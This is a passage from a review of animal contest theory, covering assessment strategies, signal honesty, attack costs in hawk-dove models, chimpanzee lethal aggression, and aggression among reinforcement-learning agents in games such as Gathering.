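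2. Every display or push gives it one sample, which equals the true difference plus a random error.
3. It averages its samples. If a single sample has a typical error of s, the average of n samples has a typical error of s/√n, so four times as many samples halve the error.
4. It leaves when the average falls below a threshold. Early in the contest the threshold is far below zero, because one bad sample may be chance. It rises as the estimate becomes more precise.
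5. If neither animal leaves, they continue, or move on to an act that costs more but measures strength better.

The outcome depends strongly on how evenly matched the rivals are. For example, suppose each display has an error of 1 unit and takes 0.2 points from each animal, while a wrestling bout has an error of only 0.25 units and takes 2 points. As a simple rule, an animal leaves once the average of its samples is two typical errors below zero. If a weaker animal's samples average to the true difference, it needs the following number of displays or bouts before it leaves.

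| True difference in strength | Displays needed | Cost to each animal | Wrestling bouts needed | Cost to each animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 3.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 12.8 | 4 | 8 |

Halving the difference in strength between rivals quadruples the number of displays needed to tell which is stronger. At a difference of 0.25, relying on displays alone would use up 12.8 points, more than a prize of 10. A wrestling bout uses as many points as 10 displays but provides as much information as 16, so it is the better choice for closely matched rivals but wasteful for unequal ones.

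The animals don't know in advance which kind of contest they are in. Compared with wrestling immediately, displaying up to four times and wrestling only if neither has left saves them 1.2 to 1.8 points in the two unequal contests and loses them 0.8 in the two close ones. Displaying first is therefore better unless most rivals are closely matched. In the full model the threshold also depends on the value of the prize and the cost of each act, but the main prediction is still that evenly matched rivals fight longest and escalate furthest.

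A higher cost of fighting can shorten this last group of contests but does not eliminate them. Parker and Rubenstein (1981), in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, concluded that selection favors short contests when costs are high relative to the prize, when each round is informative, and when the rivals differ greatly in ability. Software agents often don't differ much in ability. In Gathering, every agent has the same beam, and an agent's advantage in a fight comes mainly from its position and the direction it faces.

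### Fish, deer and sheep

Fights between *Nannacara anomala*, a small South American cichlid fish, roughly follow a sequence of broadside display, tail-beating and then mouth-wrestling. Enquist and Jakobsson (1986), in *Decision Making and Assessment in the Fighting Behaviour of Nannacara anomala*, paired fish that clearly differed in weight. The closer the two weights were, the longer the fight lasted and the more likely the fish were to go from tail-beating to wrestling. Leimar and McNamara report that a version of the sequential assessment game with several behaviors broadly matched data from this species. Less taxing and less informative acts came early, while more taxing and more informative ones appeared in long contests between similar fish.

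*Weight asymmetry and sequential assessment in convict cichlid contests* (Koops and Grant, 1993) describes staged fights in a related species, between fish whose weights differed by 2% to nearly fivefold. The fish went through lateral display, biting, mouth-wrestling and circling in a consistent order, and contests were shorter when the weights were more unequal. The fights also confirmed the sequential assessment model's prediction that if a pair completed a phase and moved on to the next, the length of that phase didn't depend on their weights. However, the phases overlapped, so they were less distinct than in the model.

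Red deer contests also escalate in stages. Among Dall sheep, a ram that joins a new group takes a rank that depends partly on his horn size, and he physically fights only rams of about his own size. In some species, contests have no clear phases, and according to Leimar and McNamara, game theorists have not settled why contests in other species do.

Different phases of a fight may also test different traits. *Assessment of Swimming Performance, Body Size and Aggression in a Dwarf Cichlid*, a thesis on *Nannacara anomala*, links the three phases of the fish's fights to three components of fighting ability: aggressiveness, body size and swimming performance. If that is right, wrestling gives the rivals new information, not just a more precise measure of what they had already assessed.

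### Contests that only look like assessment

Most of this evidence has a serious weakness. Close contests would last longer even if the animals paid no attention to each other.

Suppose every animal stays in a contest for one minute per kilogram of its own weight, regardless of its rival. Against an 8 kg rival, a 2 kg animal leaves after two minutes and a 7 kg animal leaves after seven. The more even contest lasts longer, although neither animal has compared itself with its rival. This happens because, against a given winner, a more evenly matched loser is heavier and so stays longer. A contest between animals of 2 kg and 3 kg would distinguish this rule from one based on comparing weights, since the animals also differ by only 1 kg but the contest lasts just two minutes.

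Biologists call it self-assessment when an animal gives up at a limit set by its own costs. In mutual assessment, it gives up when it judges the rival to be stronger. Self-assessment has two main versions. In the energetic war of attrition, an animal's costs come only from its own actions, such as the energy it uses in display, and weaker animals reach their limit sooner. In the cumulative assessment model, damage from the rival also counts toward the limit. A strong rival does damage faster and so shortens the contest, even though the loser never estimates the rival's strength. An animal's own attacks can also damage it, which the next section covers.

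In 2003, Phil Taylor and Robert Elwood proposed a way to separate these explanations. Researchers measure how contest duration varies with the loser's fighting ability and, separately, with the winner's. They then check whether two evenly matched strong animals fight longer than two evenly matched weak ones. *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies* (Camerlink, Turner and colleagues, 2017) sets out most of the predictions in the table.

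| Explanation | Stronger losers | Stronger winners | Equal pairs, as both get stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energetic war of attrition | Longer contests | Little or no effect | Longer contests |
| Cumulative assessment | Longer contests | Shorter contests | Longer contests |
| Mutual assessment | Longer contests | Shorter contests | No change |

Camerlink and colleagues note that most earlier studies reporting mutual assessment used analyses that could not rule out the other explanations. The link between weight difference and fight duration in cichlids doesn't rule them out either. The constant length of completed phases is better evidence for sequential assessment because it was a more specific prediction.

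An experiment with pigs suggests that one species can use both self-assessment, where an animal judges only its own strength, and mutual assessment, where it also judges its rival's. Researchers staged contests between 10-week-old pigs that had never fought a stranger, and again when the pigs were 13 weeks old. In between, 55% of the 316 pigs spent time in new groups, where they fought repeatedly. In the first contests, costs rose with the loser's weight and were unaffected by the winner's, which indicates self-assessment. Pigs with a lot of fighting experience showed the same pattern in the second contests. But among pigs whose only experience was one earlier contest, the period before fighting was shorter when the winner was heavier, as mutual assessment predicts. This effect disappeared once fighting started.

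Killifish also switch from mutual assessment early in a contest to self-assessment after escalation. A study that measures only a contest's total duration could therefore miss assessment that happened at the start. In the pigs, a little experience seemed to help assessment, but a lot did not. A later section covers learned dominance and experiments with robots that display.

The Taylor and Elwood test also assumes that fighting ability rises in proportion to the measured trait. Palaoro and Briffa (2017), in *Weaponry and defenses in fighting animals*, argue that this is often wrong. In some beetles, horns grow far faster than the rest of the body. If weapons outgrow defenses, two large animals may do each other so much damage that one quickly reaches its limit. Contests between evenly matched animals would then get longer with size up to a point and shorter beyond it, so a researcher expecting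 a linear relationship might miss evidence of self-assessment.

*Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics* (Haluts, Jordan and Gov, 2023) argues that experiments rarely give more than anecdotal support for one class of model over another. It suggests tracking how animals approach and avoid each other during a contest. Researchers can measure these movements directly, but they can seldom measure fighting ability itself.

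### Do costly contests favor assessment?

One might expect animals to assess their rivals most carefully where fighting is most dangerous. An animal that always fights to its own limit takes as much injury as it can bear each time it loses, and those injuries add up over its lifetime. The same habit would do it little harm where contests consist of safe displays.

In *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025) tested this question by combining published results from 36 species. Each of the 80 effect sizes, 40 for losers and 40 for winners, was a correlation (converted to Fisher's Z) between contest duration and a trait that predicts victory, such as body size. They classed contests as high-cost in the 22 species whose rivals used weapons in physical contact, and as low-cost in the other 14, which fought without weapons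 or without contact.

| | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| High-cost, losers | Positive correlation | Positive correlation |
| High-cost, winners | Negative correlation | No consistent correlation |
| Low-cost, losers | Positive correlation | No clear correlation |
| Low-cost, winners | No correlation | No clear correlation |

The high-cost species thus fitted the energetic war of attrition, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The correlations depended significantly on the combination of contest cost and whether the animal had won or lost (QM = 19.41, df = 3). Among the low-cost species, five seemed to use self-assessment, five mutual assessment, and four fitted neither. Contests escalated from less costly to more costly acts in 20 of the 22 high-cost species and 10 of the 14 low-cost ones.

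Massote and colleagues favor the explanation that large weapons evolve where winning makes a great difference to an animal's reproduction. An animal that can expect few or no offspring after leaving, such as a male fig wasp, has little reason to find out that its rival is stronger, because it should fight anyway. Male damselflies, by contrast, can look for another territory or mate in another way after losing, and some of them do assess their rivals. High fighting costs would therefore result from the same conditions that make animals fight on, and would not themselves favor assessment.

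This fits Enquist and Leimar's account of fatal fighting. But the researchers arrived at their explanation after seeing the result, and they acknowledge that suitable comparisons of winners' and losers' lifetime reproduction are lacking. They also suggest that animals may be unable to gather information about a rival while grappling with it, or that animals with larger weapons may be better at withstanding attacks from such weapons. In fiddler crabs, for example, males with stronger claws also have tougher ones.

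Weapons are also a poor measure of what contests cost. Stags pushing with locked antlers count as high-cost in this scheme, although antlers are suited to pushing and these matches usually end without serious injury. Exhausting displays count as low-cost because they involve no weapon. The hypothesis concerns how much a contest reduces an animal's survival and reproduction over its lifetime, which biologists have not measured for most species.

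The averages may also hide real differences, since sampling error could not explain about 87% of the variation between effect sizes. A zero average for winners can come from species in which the winner's strength never matters, or from a mixture in which it shortens some contests and lengthens others. Researchers have found mutual assessment in mantis shrimps, whose weapons strike with enough force to injure. Studies may also miss rivals that part at first sight, because there is no contest to measure.

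The result therefore counts against a simple rule that dangerous contests produce careful assessment, but it is too weak to show that well-armed animals ignore their rivals' strength. The risk of serious injury gives an animal a reason to look for signs that it will lose, but those signs can become irrelevant if leaving empty-handed would be very harmful.

### When a display is reliable

Assessment also depends on displays that reliably indicate strength. If weak animals could produce the same display as strong ones without loss or risk, they would all do so, and rivals would gain nothing by responding to it. Displays can replace fights only if weak animals either cannot bluff or would lose more than they gain by it.

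A stag's roar seems to give reliable information about his size or strength, because a weak stag either can't produce a strong stag's roar or would lose more than he gained by doing so. Pushing is even harder to fake, since it uses the same strength that would decide a fight.

A mane can make an animal look larger without making it stronger. Maynard Smith and Parker found that this kind of bluff spreads if rivals can't detect it. A bluffer does especially well if it looks big but still behaves according to its real size, because it gains from rivals' caution without starting fights it would lose. Rivals could counter the bluff by evolving the ability to detect it.

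Whether the ability to see a rival's real size spreads depends on the injury cost. An animal with this ability benefits when it recognizes that a rival who looks equal is actually weaker or stronger. It does worse when it stands up to a rival who looks larger but is really its equal, because the two may then fight. If both situations are equally common, the ability spreads only when the injury cost, C, is less than twice the value of the contested resource, V. Very dangerous weapons can therefore protect bluffers by making it too risky to challenge them.

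Punishing a bluff can have the opposite effect. In *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*, Hurd (1997) modeled signals that cost nothing to make, such as a patch of colored feathers. In the model, animals are either strong or weak, and the strong always beat the weak. Each animal signals its strength, attacks any rival that signals the same strength, flees from one that signals more, and gives one that signals less time to escape. A weak animal that pretends to be strong scares off other weak animals, but a strong rival attacks it at once.

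Suppose two animals compete for a prize worth 10, and each loses 3 in a fight between equals. Strong and weak rivals are equally common. An honest weak animal gets nothing from a strong rival and an average of 5 − 3 = 2 from a weak one, so it averages 1 overall. A weak animal that bluffs gets 10 from a weak rival, but a strong one attacks it. If it loses 9 in that attack, it averages 0.5 and honesty is better. If it loses only 7, it averages 1.5 and bluffing is better. For honesty to do at least as well as bluffing, the loss from a stronger rival's attack must exceed the loss from a fight between equals by at least half the prize. The bluffer suffers this loss even if it runs away, so here greater damage to the victim, d, keeps signals honest and helps animals avoid fights.

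Adding a cost to the signal itself doesn't work as well. Hurd found that if a display of strength has the same fixed cost for everyone, strong animals are the first to stop using it, because they can beat weak rivals anyway and gain little by scaring them off. Above a certain cost, the only stable arrangement in which both signals are used has weak animals making the costly display and strong ones making the cost-free display. Costs can make a display of strength reliable only if it costs strong animals less, as a loud roar presumably does. Hurd's model describes simultaneous signals in contests over minor resources, such as a few seeds at a feeder, so it may not extend to fights over a harem or a territory.

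Signals of intent are harder to explain than signals of strength, since any animal can act determined. Early theorists expected rivals to ignore such signals, for the same reason that an animal in a war of attrition should hide its limit. Enquist later showed that such signals could be reliable if a less motivated animal risks attack by a highly motivated one when it exaggerates. Birds with more at stake do tend to use stronger threats, according to Leimar and McNamara. But many birds produce long sequences of different threats, and attacks do not always follow. No existing model explains these patterns in detail.

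## What an attack costs the attacker

The injury cost, C, deters an attacker only if its rival might fight back and win. The attacker's cost, k, applies even when the rival does nothing, because striking uses energy and may damage the attacker's own body or weapon.

### Damage from one's own blows

In the cumulative assessment model, an animal gives up once its energy use and the damage from its rival reach a limit. Lane and Briffa (2017), in *The Price of Attack*, argued that biologists should also count the damage an animal does to itself by attacking:

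accumulated cost = energy used + damage received + self-inflicted damage

When attacking also hurts the attacker, each blow brings both animals closer to giving up. The outcome and length of the contest then depend heavily on the ratio of the damage an attacker does to the damage it suffers. Suppose two animals each give up after losing 30 points, every strike does 6 points of damage to its target, and energy use is negligible. At a ratio of 6 to 1, an attacker can drive off a passive rival with five strikes and lose only 5 points. At 1 to 1, it reaches its own limit on the same strike as its rival. If both animals attack, each loses 7 points per exchange at 6 to 1, and the contest lasts five exchanges. At 1 to 1, each loses 12 points per exchange, and the contest lasts three.

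Beadlet sea anemones can't attack without harming themselves. They fight by scraping special stinging tentacles along a rival's body. Pieces of the attacker's tissue tear off, stick to the rival and kill the flesh around them. An anemone that sticks more pieces to its rival is more likely to win, but each piece leaves a hole in the tentacle it came from. The holes seem to heal within a week.

An Asian rhinoceros beetle that fights risks damaging its horn, but the damage isn't certain. In one population, about 21% of males had some horn damage. Larger horns do more harm to rivals but also break more easily. A broken horn never grows back, and its owner can no longer fight for access to females. Among tule elk, more than 80% of rutting males break an antler, but this hardly affects their success in fights that season, and they grow new antlers the next year. A rare injury can therefore harm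 an attacker far more than a common one. In deer, k is also hard to separate from C, because the rival's pushing may do as much to break an antler as the owner's.

*The prevalence of weapon damage* (Lane and McCullough, 2025) combined 82 measurements from 74 species. On average, 9.4% of animals had a damaged weapon. The average was 20.3% for species that can regrow their weapons and 6.3% for those that can't, as one would expect if animals take more risks with weapons they can replace. Lane and McCullough predict that species with replaceable weapons also escalate sooner, but they did not test this. The 6.3% may be too low, because many of the measurements behind it come from beetles in museums, and collectors seem to overlook damaged animals. For the Asian rhinoceros beetle, the museum rate was 2%, compared with 4% and 6% in two field studies, even though those studies counted mainly serious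 damage.

Even certain death does not always deter an attacker. Workers of the stingless bee *Trigona hyalinata* bite intruders and die because they don't let go. Lane and Briffa point out that the colony bears this loss. A worker that would have had few or no offspring anyway loses little reproductively by dying.

A tackling program in American football comes close to an experiment on k. A player who tackles head first risks hurting his own head, and a helmet makes this risk seem smaller. Lane and Briffa describe how some players in the program practiced tackling without helmets. Within one season, these players had 28% fewer head impacts than a control group that practiced with helmets. The practice may also have improved their technique, so the greater risk may not explain the whole difference.

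### A price on every attack in the hawk-dove game

Adding k to the hawk-dove game shows how a price on attacking differs from a risk of injury. Suppose a hawk pays k in every contest, even against a dove that retreats at once:

| | Rival plays hawk | Rival plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 − k | V − k |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

Before costs, playing hawk brings V/2 more than playing dove against either kind of rival. A hawk pays k every time, and it loses C/2 on average whenever its rival is also a hawk. If p is the share of hawks, the two strategies therefore earn the same when

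V/2 = k + pC/2

and solving this gives

p = (V − 2k)/C

The hawk share reaches zero when k is V/2, whatever the injury cost C. A lone hawk among doves never gets into a fight, so C does not affect its payoff, but k still reduces it.

With V = 10 and C = 20, the stable outcomes are:

| Attacker's cost k | Share of hawks | Contests that become fights | Expected injury per contest | Attack costs per contest | Average payoff per animal |
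|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 30% | 9% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Without a cost to the attacker, C would have to rise from 20 to about 33 to bring the hawk share down to 30%. The average payoff would again be 3.5, because at a stable mixture it depends only on V and the share of hawks. But injuries would account for all 3 points lost per contest, compared with 1.8 of the 3 when k is 2.

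Setting k too low can be worse than leaving it at zero. If V is 10 and C is 5, every animal plays hawk until k exceeds 2.5. Raising k from 0 to 2.5 therefore prevents no fights and reduces the average payoff from 2.5 to zero. It does not increase the harm from injuries, though, whereas raising C from 5 to 10 doubled it.

These results also assume that the attacker loses k in every attack. Lane and Briffa suggest that self-inflicted damage would increase C in the hawk-dove game, which fits a stag whose antlers break only when a rival pushes back. If hawks lose k only when they fight other hawks, the hawk share is V/(C + 2k). With C = 20 and k = 5, that share is 33%, compared with zero if hawks lose k in every attack.

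A beadlet anemone tears its tissue whether or not its rival stings back, so its loss is closer to a penalty on every attack. Lane and Briffa leave open why these anemones still sting each other. In the game, hawks can persist if k is less than half the value of the prize, but it is unclear how much the torn tissue harms an anemone.

### When numbers make killing cheap

Animals can also lose less in an attack by outnumbering the victim. In 1999 the primatologist Richard Wrangham proposed the imbalance-of-power hypothesis to explain why chimpanzees kill their neighbors. Under this hypothesis, selection favors such killing where groups are hostile and one party can attack another at almost no risk. Members of a chimpanzee community travel in parties of changing size, so a large party sometimes meets a lone neighbor. Both k and the chance of injury are then small for each attacker.

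Wilson, Boesch, Wrangham and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, combined five decades of records from 18 communities of chimpanzees and four of bonobos, a closely related ape. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees: 58 observed, 41 inferred and 53 suspected. The bonobo records contained one suspected killing.

Of the 99 observed or inferred chimpanzee killings, 62 had victims from another community, even though neighbors seldom meet. At one site, chimpanzees encountered members of another community on only 1.9% of the days observers followed them. In the 30 intercommunity attacks with complete counts, the attackers outnumbered the defenders by a median of 8 to 1. The ratio ranged from equal numbers to 32 to 1.

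These ratios fit the hypothesis, but they cover only encounters that ended in a killing. To show that superior numbers lead to attacks, researchers would also need to know how often large parties meet lone neighbors without attacking. Comparisons between kinds of attack and between populations give some further support. According to *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, gang attacks within a chimpanzee community involve fewer attackers, last longer and carry a higher risk of wounds than attacks on neighbors. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* suggests that plentiful, predictable food may lead to fewer killings in some populations because it lets chimpanzees travel in larger mixed parties, which are harder to outnumber.

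Humans can also make killing safer for the killer through surprise and community agreement. *Targeted conspiratorial killing* describes executions among hunter-gatherers in which the killer, often a relative of the victim, strikes from ambush. A weapon and surprise reduce the danger from the victim. The community's agreement that the victim should die also protects the killer, whom others might otherwise treat as a threat and kill.

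Whom chimpanzees kill depends on what the attackers could gain as well as on what the attack costs them. Attackers sometimes took an infant from its mother and killed it but left her alive, although they seemed able to kill her too. At Ngogo in Uganda, chimpanzees killed many of their neighbors and expanded their territory. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* reports that the females there then had more offspring and that more of their infants survived.

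The Ngogo community later split in two, and members of one group have killed members of the other (Dunn, 2026, *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?*). By April 2026 the known toll was seven adult males and 17 infants (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Animals in combat mode*). Chimpanzees that share a community already have many chances to gang up on one another, so the killings after the split suggest that hostility between groups matters as well as opportunity.

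### Do people cause the killings?

Some researchers instead blame the killings on human activity, such as clearing forest, hunting, spreading disease or feeding chimpanzees. If they are right, killings should be most common where people disturb chimpanzees most. Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing 16 statistical models of how often killings occurred in each community. The best model used only the number of adult males and the population density. The data supported it 6.8 times as strongly as a model based on three measures of human impact: past feeding, the size of the protected area and a disturbance rating.

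Ngogo had the highest rate of killing, although it was relatively undisturbed and nobody had ever fed the chimpanzees there. Observers recorded no killings at Bossou, the site that people had changed most. The rate of killing also did not rise over the decades, once the researchers allowed for the growing number of communities under study.

The evidence is less clear about which of the other factors matter. Only population density had a clear effect when Wilson and colleagues left out Ngogo, and only the number of males did when they added either the suspected killings or the bonobo data. Neither factor directly measures the cost of attacking, since both could also increase competition for food or mates. The statistical comparison is therefore stronger evidence against the human-disturbance explanation than for the imbalance-of-power hypothesis specifically.

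*chimpanzee violence explained*, an essay published by ProSocial World, rejects Wilson and colleagues' conclusion and argues that chimpanzees are adapting to a long local history of habitat destruction, crop raiding and poaching. A single disturbance rating per site could miss such a history, so disturbance may still contribute to killings in some places. But disturbance does not explain why the highest rate of killing occurred at a site with so little of it.

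### Experiments with software agents

In software, a researcher could keep the damage from an attack fixed and vary only the attacker's penalty. Few if any multi-agent learning experiments seem to have done this. In the game Gathering, Leibo and colleagues varied the supply of apples and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game, but firing never carried a penalty.

In other games, attackers lose a fixed number of points. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) both use a beam that agents can fire to punish one another. An agent loses 1 point, the value of one apple, each time it fires, and the victim loses 50 points if hit. Because the attacker's loss per shot is fixed, the results can't show how agents would respond to a larger one.

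*Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018) describes a survival game in which an agent loses 0.1 points for attacking another agent and gains 5 for eating. When there were 225 agents, they learned to gather food and did not kill each other. When there were 630, those near the food rushed towards it, while those farther away formed groups and killed other agents. The penalty for attacking was the same in both cases, so crowding explains the change in behavior.

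That cost was also very low, at 0.1 points. If two agents were competing for one piece of food, the hawk-dove game suggests that attacking would remain worthwhile until it cost 2.5 points, 25 times as much. The smaller population remained peaceful anyway, presumably because its members could eat without fighting.

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) varied how much damage an attack does rather than how much the attacker loses by making it. Their agents evolve rather than learn from reward. A small neural network controls each agent, and the agent's offspring inherit a copy with random changes. Every action uses a little energy and water. An agent that kills another can eat the resources its victim was carrying.

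At full strength, one attack removes 10 health points and kills any agent it hits. When the researchers halved the damage, agents attacked much less often, fewer attacks were fatal, and the population grew. Halving the damage again had little further effect. The researchers ran each setting four times.

Each strike cost the attacker the same throughout this experiment, but weaker strikes made it more costly to kill a healthy agent. An attacker needed two strikes at half strength, or four at quarter strength, to kill a victim with all 10 health points, which gave the victim more time to escape. Agents may have attacked less because kills tended to cost more or because each strike achieved less, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

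*Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (2013) comes closest to testing k alone. It uses a mathematical model that varies the cost to the winner of a fight separately from the cost to the loser. Two animals of different sizes adjust their strategies as they interact. Depending on the costs and the difference in size, they keep fighting, they share the resource, or one dominates the other. But the animals choose only between hawk and dove, so the model can't show whether agents that have to learn how to move, gather food and aim would respond the same way.

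For such agents, the hawk-dove game predicts that, if the damage stays fixed, attacks on rivals that don't fight back should stop being worthwhile once k exceeds V/2 plus the removal gain, g. To test this, researchers would have to record who fired first, because an agent that fires back incurs the same penalty. A penalty high enough to discourage retaliation but too low to stop unprovoked attacks could make attacking safer.

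## Damage to the victim as a gain for the attacker

In the hawk-dove game, once the harm from injury, C, exceeds the value of the prize, raising C further makes hawks rarer. Leibo and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in Gathering, their apple-collecting game. Their agents attacked each other more when a hit kept its target out of play for longer.

### The Gathering experiment

Two agents share a small grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. An apple grows back after a set number of steps, which the researchers varied to make apples scarce or plentiful. At each step an agent can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire its beam. It sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side.

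Two hits remove a rival without changing either agent's score, so the attacker gains only by collecting apples that the absent rival would have taken. The researchers also varied how long the rival stayed out. Training lasted 40 million steps, or about 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

Leibo and colleagues measured aggression as the number of times agents fired per unit of time that both agents were in play. Agents became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or a tagged agent was out of play for a long time, and were less aggressive when apples were plentiful or tagged agents returned quickly. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

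The firing rate is a rough measure of aggression because it counts misses and hits equally. If it included shots fired while the rival was away, it would also exaggerate aggression in the games with long absences.

When the researchers paired policies from the most peaceful and the most aggressive settings, most of the resulting social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas, in which an agent has two reasons to attack. One is greed, since an agent that removes a peaceful rival has all the apples to itself. The other is fear, since a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some.

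The second reason doesn't apply in the ordinary hawk-dove game, where the best reply to a hawk when C exceeds V is to play dove, because a dove retreats unhurt. In Gathering, an agent that doesn't fight back still gets tagged, so its best reply to an attacker is to attack.

### Who loses during an absence

An attacker incurs what Leibo and colleagues call the "conflict-cost" only if its rival hits back. Otherwise the victim bears the loss, and the attacker collects apples in the meantime.

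A simple calculation shows how this produces both main results. Suppose apples are scarce enough that the two agents eat all of them, and each gets one every 20 steps. An attack takes 10 steps of chasing and aiming, during which the attacker misses out on half an apple. While the rival is away, the attacker gets the rival's share too. An absence of 10 steps only makes up for the missed half apple, but an absence of 25 steps brings 1.25 extra apples and one of 100 steps brings 5.

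If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, the attacker is already collecting as fast as it can, so the rival's absence brings it nothing and the 10 steps are wasted. Leibo and colleagues give the same explanation for why agents in very rich environments did not learn to attack.

Their experiment therefore doesn't contradict the hawk-dove prediction, which concerns a loss the attacker risks. But a longer absence raises the damage to the victim (d), the removal gain (g), and the loss an attacker suffers if its rival tags it instead, all at once. A researcher could separate them by halving the growth of apples whenever an agent is away. The victim would lose as much as before, but the attacker would gain almost nothing.

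### A hawk-dove game in which yielding hurts

We can model a game like Gathering by changing the hawk-dove game so that a dove loses d when it meets a hawk, instead of retreating unhurt. An attacker also loses k by attacking, and gains g if it defeats or removes its rival.

| | Rival plays hawk | Rival plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V + g − C)/2 − k | V + g − k |
| Dove | −d | V/2 |

As an illustration, let V = 10 and g = 6, and let an injury cost 20 whether or not the injured agent was fighting, so that C = d = 20. These numbers don't come from any experiment. The payoffs become:

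| | Rival plays hawk | Rival plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −2 − k | 16 − k |
| Dove | −20 | 5 |

A rare hawk among doves does better than they do if 16 − k > 5, or k < 11. A rare dove among hawks does worse than they do if −2 − k > −20, or k < 18. So when k is below 11, attacking is better whatever the rival does. Between 11 and 18, all-dove and all-hawk populations are both stable, and above 18 only all-dove populations are.

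In the middle range, the outcome depends on how many agents attack at the start. Attacking and holding back earn the same when the share of hawks is (k − 11)/7. Above that share, hawks spread, and below it they die out.

| Attacker's cost k | Stable outcome | Share of hawks needed for war | Payoff per agent in war | Payoff per agent in peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | War | Any | −7 | Not stable |
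| 12 | Either | More than 14% | −14 | 5 |
| 15 | Either | More than 57% | −17 | 5 |
| 17 | Either | More than 86% | −19 | 5 |
| 20 | Peace | War not stable | Not stable | 5 |

Preventing a war therefore takes a smaller penalty than ending one. A penalty of 12 keeps a peaceful population peaceful, but if every agent already attacks, the same penalty lowers all their rewards without stopping the attacks. Agents that start by acting at random begin between these two states.

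If k, g and d are all zero, half the population plays hawk, as in the ordinary game with a C of 20. Adding a removal gain of 6 raises that share to 85%. If hawks can also do more than 2 points of damage to a dove, no doves remain, because yielding is now worse than fighting.

This damage also makes C a weaker deterrent. If doves escape unhurt and k is zero, they can enter a population of hawks once C exceeds 16. If they lose 20 to every hawk they meet, C would have to exceed 56 for them to enter.

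If a deadlier weapon raises C and d equally, war becomes harder to leave. Hawks can then keep out doves as long as k is below (V + g + C)/2, which is 18 when C is 20 and 28 when C is 40. The penalty needed to keep a peaceful population peaceful is 11 in both cases, because nobody in that population gets hurt.

Agents therefore show restraint only when yielding is safe enough. With k at 12, for example, a violent population returns to peace if an agent that yields to a hawk loses less than 14, and stays violent if it loses more. But safety alone is not enough. Even when doves are perfectly safe, 85% of agents play hawk if attacking carries no penalty, because the prize and the removal gain still reward it.

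The three ranges also match the reasons for attacking that Leibo and colleagues distinguish. Below 11, agents have reason to attack from both greed and fear, as in most of the Gathering dilemmas, where attackers lost only a little time. Between 11 and 18, only fear remains, and above 18 agents have neither reason. The match is encouraging, but the calculation leaves out strategies that hold back and then retaliate, and the agents in Gathering could learn far more than two ways of behaving.

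### Patience, experience and larger networks

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents while keeping the rules of the game fixed. Agents with a higher discount factor attacked more readily, as expected given the delay between an attack and its reward.

The earlier example shows how strong this effect can be. An attacker gives up its share of the apples for 10 steps, then collects a double share until its rival returns. Its net gain, in apples discounted to the moment it decides to attack, is:

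| Length of the rival's absence | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | −0.05 | −0.21 |
| 25 steps | +0.53 | −0.16 |
| 100 steps | +2.39 | −0.15 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the attack would not produce a net gain for the attacker even if the rival never came back. With a discount factor of 0.99, it produces a net gain if the rival stays away for at least 12 steps.

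Leimar and McNamara argue that a valuable future usually discourages animals from fighting, since a stag that fights puts his later breeding seasons at risk. An agent in Gathering, by contrast, risks only a temporary absence, and hardly risks that against a peaceful rival. Patience therefore increases what the agent gains without much increasing what it could lose. If losing a fight removed an agent for good, a patient agent would have more reason to avoid rivals that fight back, but it would still have no reason to spare rivals that don't.

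Leibo and colleagues trained agents on stored batches of recent experience with a rival, and found that agents with batches of 1 million steps attacked less than those with batches of 100,000. The researchers suggest that extra experience helps an agent dodge the beam more than it helps it aim. If so, learning to dodge made attacks less profitable, even though the rules for firing and removal stayed the same.

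Agents with larger neural networks attacked more. Collecting apples hardly requires attention to the other agent, but hitting a moving rival does. A small network may not be able to learn to do this, so an agent can be peaceful because it is bad at fighting.

Larger networks made agents cooperate more in Wolfpack, a second game from the same work, so more capable agents are not always more aggressive. In this game, two wolves chase a prey animal, and when one catches it, every wolf close enough gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Cooperation is the harder skill because the wolves have to hunt together or wait for each other. A larger network seems to help agents learn whichever profitable behavior is harder. A higher discount factor made agents less cooperative in both games.

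### Weaker strikes in an evolving population

In Gathering, the damage to a victim is how long it is out of the game. Bejjani and colleagues varied how many health points an attack removed in an experiment with evolving agents. Attacks became much rarer when the damage fell from 10 health points to 5, but their frequency changed little when it fell again to 2.5.

A killer could eat what its victim had been carrying, and it also had one competitor fewer. Weaker strikes postponed both gains.

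When strikes were weaker, agents moved and ate more often and held a larger share of the world's biomass, which they need to reproduce. The researchers explain that selection favors attacks less when they are less lethal, so the agents' descendants also become less skilled at attacking.

Weaker weapons led to less fighting here, as shorter absences did in Gathering. In both cases, less damage to the victim meant less profit for the attacker. By contrast, the ordinary hawk-dove game, with C above V, predicts more fighting when weapons are weaker.

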